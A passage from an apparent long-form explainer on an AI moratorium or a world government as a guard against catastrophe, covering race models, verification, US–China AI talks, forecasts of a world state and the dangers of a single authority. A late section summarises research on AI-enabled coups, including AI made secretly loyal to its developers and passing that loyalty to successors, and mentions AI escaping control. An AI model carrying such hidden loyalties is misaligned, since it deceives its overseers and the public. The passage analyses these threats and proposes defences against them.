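| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0. A C of 1.6 then means that catastrophe is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory. That is a low threshold if catastrophe could mean human extinction. A government that took the 15 per cent risk seriously and set C at, say, 20 would pause in every row of the table, even if its rival was racing.

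Unequal states may find it harder to stop racing. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the weaker state races, because that gamble is its best chance of winning. A leader that wanted a moratorium would then have to lower W by making losing less painful, for instance by sharing the benefits of superintelligence.

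Some of the model's assumptions make a moratorium look more appealing than it would be. If both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the winner's advantage, so a pause in the model resembles a careful race more than a lasting ban. A leader would have less reason to accept a ban that took away that advantage.

The model also uses a single variable, r, to set both how dangerous racing is and how much it helps. A confident government might think that racing would help just as much but carry a risk of only 5 per cent. Adapting the first formula to that belief raises the lowest threshold in the table's first row from 1.6 to about 6.8.

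Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the official AI safety institutes set up since 2023 and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned that poll and campaigns for a ban. In their model, public concern matters only if leaders share it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

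### How could each side check on the other?

In the world of trust, a moratorium depends on each state being confident that the other has stopped. Patell and Guest write that inspectors have to confirm both that known AI systems comply with the agreement and that no powerful systems exist in secret. Methods for checking known systems are still at an early stage, and a country may be reluctant to allow checks that reveal how its best AI works. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

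A limit on the largest data centres would be easier to check than a promise that an AI will never help to trample anyone. Inspectors could count buildings and chips, but to check the promise they would have to predict how software would behave in situations that have not yet happened, and the owner could change the software after they left. Researchers have proposed security features in the chips themselves to enforce such limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several more years to develop.

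Inspectors who are unlikely to discover a secret project in any given month will probably still catch it if it takes long enough to finish. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month. A project that takes 18 months has a 15 per cent chance of staying hidden until it is finished. If better algorithms cut the time to six months, that chance rises to 53 per cent. A treaty that worked at first might therefore need more intrusive inspections as algorithms improve.

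In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that its military uses are hard to separate from its civilian ones and that thorough inspections would expose secrets, as they would have under the Baruch Plan.

One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware or watermarks that inspectors could check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to rich markets. The cartel would make later agreements easier to verify, but by itself it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. A civilian company might do so on ordinary commercial hardware.

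### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had taken first diplomatic steps on AI, but they were still far from a moratorium. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the two governments announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

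Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries had already held a first round of AI talks that month as part of their trade negotiations. They promised another by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. In late November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave the date of the next round as 27 November. It came out before that date, so it confirms only that the talks were planned.

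Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). If both countries kept to this, it would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake. But it would not limit how capable their AI became, and neither country could easily check whether the other was complying.

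The rivalry continued alongside the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in Shenzhen, and Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports only days earlier. China may find those controls more informative than friendly words, since a country that meant to stay ahead would impose them.

In September, Trump and six technology companies also signed a voluntary domestic accord, according to the Associated Press. Under it, the companies would police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. Better controls could reduce the risk of an accident at American laboratories. But the accord has no legal force, so it gives China little assurance, and it places no obligations on China or Chinese companies.

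A moratorium would require much more than the incident channel and the promise about military decisions, which don't limit the training of powerful AI or include inspections or penalties. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed, and would not allow, any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. To replace a hegemon, an agreement would have to restrain at least the most dangerous systems in both the United States and China.

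## Could a world government form by consent or by long-run growth?

The United States and China are far from agreeing on a moratorium, and neither is proposing a common government. But over thousands of years, people have gone from living in independent villages to living in about 200 states, and several scholars have tried to estimate when that number might fall to one. Others think fear of war or people's desire for respect could unite states much sooner.

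### From villages to states

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro offered an explanation for this trend in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970). He wrote that villages were independent until about 5000 BC, when they began to join together, slowly at first and then faster and faster. He thought war was the main cause. The people of a defeated village could move away if they lived in open country, but in a place like the Nile valley, with desert on both sides, they had nowhere to go and had to submit to the winner. After many such wars, one ruler controlled the whole valley.

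The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn later applied this idea to the whole world, since nobody can leave it. But critics have pointed to narrow valleys in New Guinea where people often fought and never formed a state. The theory also assumes that the winner of a war can make the loser submit. A country with a second-strike capability can refuse to submit by threatening the winner's cities, so conquest may be unable to produce a world government.

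### When would only one state be left?

In 1967 Raoul Naroll studied historical empires and put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50 per cent. In 1973 Louis Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire would keep growing exponentially, and expected it to cover all dry land by about 3500. In 1978 Carneiro estimated that there had been 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC and projected that there would be only one by about 2300.

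The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of empires on historical maps. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he fitted a logistic curve to these areas, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near a limit. The limit was the Earth's total dry land area, and the curve approached it so gradually that a world state seemed many centuries away.

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used a different measure, the "effective number" of states:

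N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Here A is the total land area, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the individual states. If all states were the same size, N would be the number of states. Four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land have an effective number of 3, because the smallest hardly counts.

By a very rough estimate, N was close to a million 5,000 years ago. By 1995 it was 24. The best-fitting curve was N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD, which means N falls by 0.19 per cent a year and reaches one around 3800. When Taagepera used populations instead of areas, N fell more slowly and reached one around 4300. But a single world state would contain all the land and all the people, so both measures of N should reach one at the same time. Adding that requirement gave a date of about 4000.

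The actual figures differ from the area curve by up to a factor of ten, so Taagepera also drew a line along the lower edge of this range. He concluded that a world state was highly unlikely to exist, even briefly, before about 2600.

In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) used 289 archaeological cases to trace political integration over 12,000 years. They fitted a quadratic curve and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) give the most recent estimates in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*.

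| Forecast | Measure | Curve or main assumption | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Historical empires | The largest state would never be smaller than the Soviet Union | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | Exponential growth | About 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | Accelerating decline | About 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | Exponential decline | 3800 by area, 4300 by population, about 4000 combined |
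| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration in 289 archaeological cases | Quadratic growth | By 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number, and size of the largest states | Exponential decline | 3700 by area, 5000 by population, 4600 combined |

### Why the dates differ so much

The dates span 2,800 years, partly because the forecasters counted different things. Most of Carneiro's 600,000 units were villages and other small groups. States have since absorbed nearly all of them, but that is weak evidence about whether the United States would merge with China. Since 1000 BC, the number of units has halved about every 260 years on average. To fall from 200 to one by 2300, it would have to halve about every 36 years.

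Small differences in the rate of decline also have large effects over such long periods. If N starts at 24 in 1995, it reaches one around 3670 if it falls by 0.19 per cent a year, and around 2630 if it falls by 0.5 per cent. Naroll's early date depended on his assumption about the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later.

The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Some of the newcomers, such as Switzerland and Japan, already existed, but most were former colonies or parts of states that had broken up. The effective number of states, which small countries barely affect, has also risen. Measured by area, it was 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, and 24 in 1995. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* (2007) describes such swings as normal, since every system of interacting polities alternates between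 more and less centralised periods.

Taagepera doubted that the world would fragment much further. Even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada and Tibet became independent, the effective number by area would stay below 30. But growth has also become harder, because many record-breaking empires gained much of their area by claiming deserts, steppe or tundra. States have now claimed nearly all such land, so a country can set a new record for area only by conquering or merging with others.

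The trend is much weaker when measured by population instead of land. The effective number of states was then about 5 in AD 100 and 15 in 1995. This figure depends heavily on India and China, which each have more than a sixth of the world's people. Counting the European Union as one state would lower today's figure by only about half a state.

None of these curves explains why states would merge in future. Taagepera calls all such extrapolations highly speculative until someone supports them with a model of the causes. They are still a useful check on predictions of a world state this century, because forming one that soon would break sharply with the past 5,000 years.

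### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, partly because political units have grown over time. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states, and now also have regional alliances and international organisations. He also expects new technology to help. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might make it easier to govern everyone, although cryptography could make it harder. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which means building things precisely from molecules, might let its owner stop everyone else from catching up.

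A singleton could also form by consent. Bostrom suggests that support for one might grow if global coordination problems became more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. Governments created the League of Nations and the United Nations in response to world wars that killed tens of millions of people, but even then they gave neither organisation its own army. A worse catastrophe might persuade them to go further, or it might leave them too poor and suspicious to cooperate.

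The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis easier to accept than a forecast with a date. Suppose a singleton has a 5 per cent chance of forming in each century. The chance that one will have formed passes 50 per cent after 14 centuries and 99 per cent after 90. If civilization also has a 5 per cent chance in each century of ending before a singleton forms, the chance that one ever forms is only about half. A singleton that took 14 centuries to form could not protect the world from a black ball in this century.

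### Wendt's inevitable world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that the world will eventually form a single state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He tentatively guesses that this will happen within 100 to 200 years, but says his argument does not depend on that figure.

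Wendt starts from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition, in which people fight those who refuse to treat them as persons in their own right. Hegel thought this struggle eventually gave individuals a shared identity and a common state. He did not expect the same to happen between states, because he considered each state self-sufficient.

Wendt thinks modern weapons have ended that self-sufficiency. States under anarchy arm themselves out of fear, so weapons become more destructive and war becomes more costly. A state that cannot protect itself alone has more reason to give others the recognition they are fighting for. Technology also makes it possible to govern much larger areas than Hegel or Kant could have imagined. In Wendt's account, states pass through five stages, each of which deals with a weakness of the one before:

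| Stage | What states accept | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits on conquest | Any state may be destroyed |
| Society of states | One another's right to exist | War is still a legitimate way to settle disputes |
| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | A state can still refuse or withdraw |
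| World state | A common authority over the use of force | None serious enough to undo it, in Wendt's view |

This world state could be much looser than a world version of a national government, which hardly any scholar in these debates supports. States could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, as long as a common authority could command a joint response to threats. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wendt as "somewhat of an outlier".

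### Is it really inevitable?

Wendt's explanation is teleological, meaning that it explains a process partly by the end it leads towards. Most social scientists reject such explanations. He answers with the example of a puppy, which does not try to become a dog but will do so unless illness or death prevents it. He also draws on theories of self-organisation, in which many local decisions produce a pattern that nobody planned. In Thomas Schelling's model, a white neighbourhood loses all its white families even though hardly any of them object to living in a mixed one. A few move out when the first black family arrives, which leads others to leave, until none remain.

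These examples show that a process can have a predictable end without anyone aiming at it, but not that international politics is such a process. We know that puppies grow into dogs because we have seen it happen many times, and Schelling could run his model to the end and check the result. But there has been only one worldwide system of states, and nobody has seen how it ends.

Vaughn Shannon objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that Wendt neglects human agency while relying on it. If a world state comes about through people's choices, people might choose differently. Shannon adds that calling the outcome inevitable draws attention away from the conditions that could make it possible. Wendt had already written that people's choices affect the route and speed to a world state, and could block progress for long periods. But if people can block progress for long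 enough to fight a nuclear war, they may be able to prevent a world state altogether.

States might also stop at an earlier stage. Kant hoped for a peaceful federation of republics, and the United States and Canada have not fought each other since the War of 1812 despite having no common government. Wendt replies that peace without a common authority remains unstable, because some state could always break it and the others would have no enforceable right to assistance. This is true, but a danger as small as the one Americans and Canadians have lived with for two centuries may never give people enough reason to change anything.

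Nationhood may satisfy the desire for recognition too. Most of the peoples who fought against colonial rule after 1945 wanted their own states rather than a share in a larger one. Wendt thinks a world state would protect this kind of recognition, since a small nation is secure only if its neighbours have to respect it. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine after promising in 1994 to respect its borders. But Ukraine responded by asking for weapons and NATO membership, which suggests that threatened nations turn to powerful allies before they think of a world authority.

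The hardest case for the theory is a great power that already has all the recognition it wants. Wendt argues that destructive weapons will spread to weaker states and groups, and a rational great power would then rather satisfy their demands than live with the threat. It might instead try to disarm them or watch them more closely. Both responses are plausible, but only satisfying their demands leads towards a world state based on consent.

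### The world federalists

World government had considerable public support in the United States just after the Second World War. Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), which argued that only a common law above nations could prevent war, became a bestseller. In a Gallup poll of August 1946, 54 per cent of Americans favoured turning the UN into a world government with control over all armed forces, including their own. Five groups merged in 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which had nearly 50,000 members two years later. More than 20 state legislatures passed resolutions in favour of the idea.

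In 1949 more than 100 members of the House of Representatives, including the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. The resolution called for strengthening the UN until it became that federation. Committees in both chambers held hearings, but Congress never passed the resolution, which would not have had the force of law even if passed.

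The movement collapsed soon afterwards. The Soviet Union, which had always been hostile to the plan, tested its bomb in August 1949. The Korean War began in June 1950, and in the anti-communist mood of the time, opponents called the federalists disloyal. Many of the state legislatures withdrew their resolutions. The federalists also disagreed among themselves about whether the new authority should deal only with war or also with poverty and justice.

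The support was real but probably shallow, because it is easy to approve of world government in a poll that leaves out what a country would have to give up. Like Bernard Baruch, the federalists also needed the agreement of a Soviet government that they had no way to persuade, even if Congress had backed them unanimously.

Thomas Weiss's "What Happened to the Idea of World Government" (2009) describes how the idea then vanished from serious discussion. Scholars turned to "global governance", the mixture of treaties, agencies, companies and charities that handle international problems without a central authority. Weiss found the term useful for describing the present but thought it had discouraged people from imagining anything better. He called for international organisations with more power over their members, though not for a full world government.

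Campbell Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, was more optimistic and saw the idea returning to mainstream scholarship. He cited Wendt's article, new textbook chapters, and universities advertising for specialists in global governance. But Weiss thought the popularity of global governance had contributed to the decline of the idea of world government, so the job advertisements are poor evidence of a revival. Interest among professors also would not make governments more willing to give up their armies.

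### Deudney's alternative

Wendt's point that modern weapons have made war far more destructive comes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who reaches a different conclusion in *Bounding Power* (2007). Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons make anarchy untenable, since no state can now do its basic job of protecting its people from destruction. But he shares Kant's fear that a world state could become despotic, so he instead proposes "negarchy", a system in which each member restrains the others and none can rule them.

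His main historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The founders wanted to stop the states from fighting one another without creating a central government strong enough to oppress them. The states gave up the right to make their own foreign policy but kept their militias, and the national army was small. The constitution divided power among several institutions so that each could check the others. This arrangement worked for more than 70 years, then ended in a civil war that killed over 600,000 people.

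For nuclear weapons, Deudney wants states to bind one another through arms control. They would keep fewer weapons, make them slower to use, and give no single person the authority to launch them. States have had some success with this approach. Without a world government, they have cut the number of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. But the remaining warheads could still destroy both the United States and Russia, and New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026.

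Mutual restraint suits weapons that only a few governments have. To stop something like Bostrom's easy bomb, the members would need a common body to police individuals everywhere, which would bring them close to the world state Deudney wanted to avoid.

### What the European Union has achieved

The European Union is the most advanced example of independent states sharing sovereignty by consent. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The founders chose these industries because armies needed coal and steel, and they wanted to make another war between France and Germany impossible. The plan resembled the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal proposal for nuclear materials, except that the governments accepted it.

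The Union now has 27 members and about 450 million people, or between 5 and 6 per cent of humanity. Its law takes priority over national law. At least 55 per cent of the governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population, can usually outvote the rest. Twenty-one members share a currency. The Union can also punish its members. In 2021 its court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for defying a ruling about Polish judges, and when Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

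So states can accept a higher authority within a few decades and without conquest, but they have mostly kept control of taxes and armed forces. The Union's budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' income, and foreign policy usually requires unanimity. France, West Germany and four other countries signed a treaty for a common European army in 1952, when they had recent memories of war and a strong common enemy. The French parliament rejected it two years later, and France still has its own nuclear weapons.

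A world government would lack several of the conditions that helped Europe. The United States protected western Europe from the Soviet Union and encouraged it to unite, whereas a world government would have no outside protector and no common enemy. The European Union admits only democracies and can turn applicants away, but an authority meant to control dangerous technology would have to include every country. The Union also lets members leave, as Britain did in 2020. That freedom probably makes countries more willing to join, but under a world government a country could use it to escape a ban on a dangerous weapon.

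The European Union's main way to put pressure on a disobedient member is to withhold money. It could do this to Poland because Poland received EU funds. A rich country that paid more into a world government's budget than it got back would have nothing similar to lose.

### Vetoes, wealth and identity

Strengthening the United Nations by amending its Charter would require the approval of two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Countries could found a new organisation without those five, but it would not include the states with the largest nuclear arsenals. A world government formed by consent would therefore need the support of the great powers, and none of them currently wants one.

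Countries would also have to agree on how to share power in a world government. If seats in a world parliament were proportional to population, India and China would have about 35 per cent of them and the United States about 4 per cent. If seats were proportional to income, the United States would have about a quarter, and most of Africa would have almost none. A compromise such as the EU's double majority could help, but countries differ much more across the world than within Europe.

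Voters in rich countries might also fear that poorer countries would vote to take their money. Suppose a world government taxed all income at 1 per cent and divided the proceeds equally among everyone. The United States, which has a quarter of world income and 4 per cent of the people, would lose about 0.8 per cent of its income. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, it would lose about 17 per cent. A constitution could limit such taxes, but poor countries would then have less reason to join.

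Differences between democracies and autocracies may be even harder to overcome. The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Sweden, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocratic governments in 2024. The Chinese Communist Party would probably not accept free elections to a world parliament, and democracies would be reluctant to obey one with members chosen by dictators. A body made up of governments, like the UN, would avoid this clash, but it would be more like a treaty organisation than a government.

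People accept being outvoted more easily when they feel they belong to the same community as the majority. After 70 years of integration, few Europeans think of themselves as European first and French or Polish second. A shared identity can grow after a government forms, as it did in many nation-states, but schools, armies and wars against outsiders helped create it there, and of these a world government would have at most schools.

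A dominant state could push the others to unite, much as the United States led the founding of the UN. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes this route as blocked for now, because American power is declining, no other state is large enough to replace it, and the other forces that favour a world state are weak. A body with power over only one dangerous technology would avoid the disputes about taxes and need much less common identity. It would still have to inspect laboratories in Russia, China and the United States, including military ones, and close them if necessary. Europe's governments have accepted only some of these powers. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, European inspectors can enter civil nuclear sites, and the European Commission can withdraw nuclear material from an operator that breaks the rules, but the treaty exempts material meant for defence.

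## Would a single authority be safe to live under?

An authority that could close military laboratories in Russia, China and the United States would be stronger than any government in history, and the people under it would have little defence if it turned against them. Critics' main objections to world government are that nobody could flee from a world tyranny or defeat it from outside, that it might last forever, that its mistakes would be hard to notice, and that rival groups might fight civil wars to control it.

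### No outside

Kant thought a world republic unattainable, and he feared a world in which one power had absorbed all the others. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He expected such a power to become a "soulless despotism" that would destroy what was good in people and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even with the danger of war.

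The political theorist Hannah Arendt fled Germany in 1933. In an essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, she called a world government with sole control of the means of violence a "forbidding nightmare of tyranny". She also saw a danger in majority rule, warning in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that an organised humanity might one day vote to get rid of some of its members.

Other countries limit the harm that a bad government can do. Bostrom points out that they may overtake the badly governed country, invade it or take in the people who leave. More than 2.5 million East Germans left for the West between 1949 and 1961, when their government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. Vietnam ended the Khmer Rouge's rule over Cambodia by invading in 1978. The law professor Ilya Somin calls moving to a better-governed place "foot voting". In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case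 against World Government*, he objects that a world government would close off opportunities for it.

Most people have little of this protection now. The United Nations estimates that only about 4 per cent of people live outside the country where they were born, and foreign armies rarely remove dictators. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. These figures suggest that a world tyrant would still have most of the enemies that tyrants have now. They do not show how tyrannies end, because a new dictator often replaced the old one.

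### Totalitarian rule without rivals

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian rule could last much longer if it had no foreign rivals. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less inclined to use terror.

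In a summary for Econlib (2005), Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian governments. To last, they need successors who still believe in the system. But to keep up with freer countries, they have to let future leaders learn about those countries, which may destroy the leaders' faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. It could keep every successor ignorant of any alternative, and it would have no rival to defeat it if its economy stagnated.

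Caplan estimates the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more:

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
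| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The genetic technology matters because a government that controlled it might breed a population too docile to rebel.

Caplan admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and they do not fit well with the rest of his chapter. His overall estimate can be 5 per cent only if the chance of the world coming down to one country is at most about 20 per cent. Yet he writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50 per cent, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5 per cent, unless he expects separate countries to survive under a world government.

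The last two rows also do not measure how much danger founding a world government would create. The number of countries could fall to one because a totalitarian state conquered the others, which would make the 25 per cent figure higher than the risk from a union of democracies.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes stable totalitarianism as not particularly likely. A regime that tried to make itself permanent would face serious technical challenges and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. A world government, however, would have no other countries outside its control to resist it.

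Caplan is also suspicious of the reasons people might give for uniting. According to an older version of the 80,000 Hours article, he sees fascism and communism as movements whose followers believed only great sacrifices could save the world from grave danger. People who want a single authority to suppress dangerous technology believe something similar. They may be right about the danger, but a would-be dictator could make the same case, and voters would find it hard to tell the two apart.

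### Mistakes with nothing to compare them to

From the 1930s to the 1960s, the Soviet government supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Biologists who disagreed with him lost their jobs, and some died in prison. Genetics kept advancing in other countries, so Soviet scientists could eventually point to what their country had missed. If a world authority had banned genetics everywhere, they would have had no foreign results to point to.

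Political reform has also often depended on comparison between countries. In an article for the World Government Research Network, Somin argues that the West's example played an important role in the fall of communism in eastern Europe. He thinks the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire later ones in Latin America.

This objection is much stronger when a government's mistake would harm only its own people than when it could harm everyone. Suppose that any government has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong policy on a difficult question. A single authority would impose the wrong policy on everyone 30 per cent of the time. If ten governments chose independently, at least one would almost certainly choose well, and the others could copy it. But there is also a 97 per cent chance that at least one would choose badly. That risk is worth taking to learn how to run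 farms or schools. If the question is whether to release a dangerous pathogen, however, one wrong choice could kill people everywhere.

So the value of experiments is a good reason to keep a world authority out of most of what governments do, but a weaker reason to deny it power over the most dangerous technologies. The authority could still make serious mistakes there, such as banning research that would have led to a vaccine.

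### Civil war instead of war between states

A world government would end war between states only in name, because any such war would become a rebellion or a civil war. The international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the prospect of world government "would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He reasoned that the central authority would need great power to protect states from one another, and that the more powerful it was, the harder they would fight to control it.

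Civil wars killed more people than wars between states in the second half of the twentieth century. James Fearon and David Laitin, in "Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War" (2003), counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, with about 3.3 million battle deaths, and roughly 127 civil wars, which killed at least 16.2 million people. But most of the civil wars took place in poor countries with weak governments. A firmly established world government might suppress rebellions as easily as rich countries do now.

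The danger would be greatest while the government was new. The World Government Research Network's *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear …* describes an argument by the political theorist Luis Cabrera, who generally supports stronger global institutions. He thinks that if people built such institutions fairly quickly, some regions would probably try to secede, and the institutions would probably respond with repression. Building them slowly would be safer, but it might take too long to stop a weapon invented in the next few decades.

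Some protections against tyranny would make civil war easier. In the world state that Wendt expects, for example, states could keep their own armies, which they could use to resist a tyrant, but also to break away or to seize the central government.

### Obedient machines

Even the most powerful dictators have needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but their troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could remove this obstacle by letting a totalitarian government watch and control a whole population without millions of willing officials. The worldwide surveillance system that Bostrom imagined would still have needed people to staff its monitoring stations.

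In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use AI to take over a country. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed nobody else. The developers of an AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves, then sell it to the army. If the system helped to design its successors, it could pass on that loyalty. A few people at a leading laboratory might have sole use of an AI that was far better than any human at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

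These methods would threaten separate countries as well as a world government. But a group that seized power in one country today would leave more than 190 others outside its control, while a group that seized a world government would control everything. AI would also protect the new rulers from the coups that removed most of the dictators Svolik counted, since generals cannot overthrow anyone if they do not control the weapons.

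Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect systems for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful ones. A world authority could adopt all these measures, but they would work only if its leaders could not quietly remove them. Control over how its AI was trained would therefore be at least as important as command of its troops.

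### Rules that never wear out

Kant expected a world despotism to collapse, and Caplan expects a dictator's death to weaken such a regime. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make an institution far more durable than any humans have run. They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to establish it and gave it the means to defend itself.

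Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals without losing any detail. Computers can already do this for ordinary data. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its constitution, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupted each year. Once a year, a machine compares the copies and corrects any that differ from the majority. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more copies fail in the same year is about one in 100 million.

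People reinterpret constitutions as times change, so preserving the text perfectly is not enough to preserve its meaning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could store the AI systems that first interpreted its rules, then run them again and consult them when a dispute arose. It could also compare its newer systems with the old ones and replace any whose goals had drifted. AI systems do not age, so the institution would never need to find and train a new generation of leaders.

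The strongest part of this argument is its claim that data can be preserved. The rest depends on whether developers can give an AI lasting goals, which nobody knows how to do reliably. If they cannot, an AI dictatorship might not last, but its AI might also escape everyone's control. Before the 2022 report, Holden Karnofsky, who believes this could be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He cited only informal notes by Riedel to support it. The 2022 report is much more thorough, but no one has tested its conclusions on a real institution.

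The same methods could preserve a good constitution, making term limits and free elections as hard to abolish as a dictatorship. But even well-meaning founders might preserve the moral mistakes of their time. A world constitution written in 1750 would probably have protected slavery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the design of new global institutions as enormously important because a world government would have no competition from other states, so its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

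If the authority were itself superintelligent, its subjects might not be able to tell whether it was governing well. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers are about as intelligent as the people they rule. Voters can usually tell whether a minister's excuse makes sense, but they might not be able to judge an excuse from a machine whose reasons no human could follow.

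### Limits written in beforehand

Supporters of a single authority reply that it need not control everything. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within it. People could then move from one region to another, and a region with bad policies could learn from its neighbours. This would answer much of the objection about mistakes and part of the objection about escape. The variety would not help if the centre itself went bad, because it would last only as long as the centre allowed.

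Deudney's system of mutual restraint would build limits on rulers into the structure of government instead of relying on their goodwill. According to *The Long View*, a review of his book *Bounding Power*, Deudney sees a difference in kind between a republic whose institutions check one another and a hierarchy restrained only by the prudence of the people at the top.

Somin agrees that a federal constitution could reduce the danger but thinks such constraints tend to deteriorate in a crisis. In the United States, federal spending has risen from about 3 per cent of national income in 1929 to more than 20 per cent now, after a depression, a world war and the growth of pensions and health care. Yet Americans still vote out their presidents, and the states still run their own schools and police. The constitution's checks have not kept the central government small, but so far they have kept it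 from becoming a dictatorship. That record covers about 240 years, which is short compared with the life of the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

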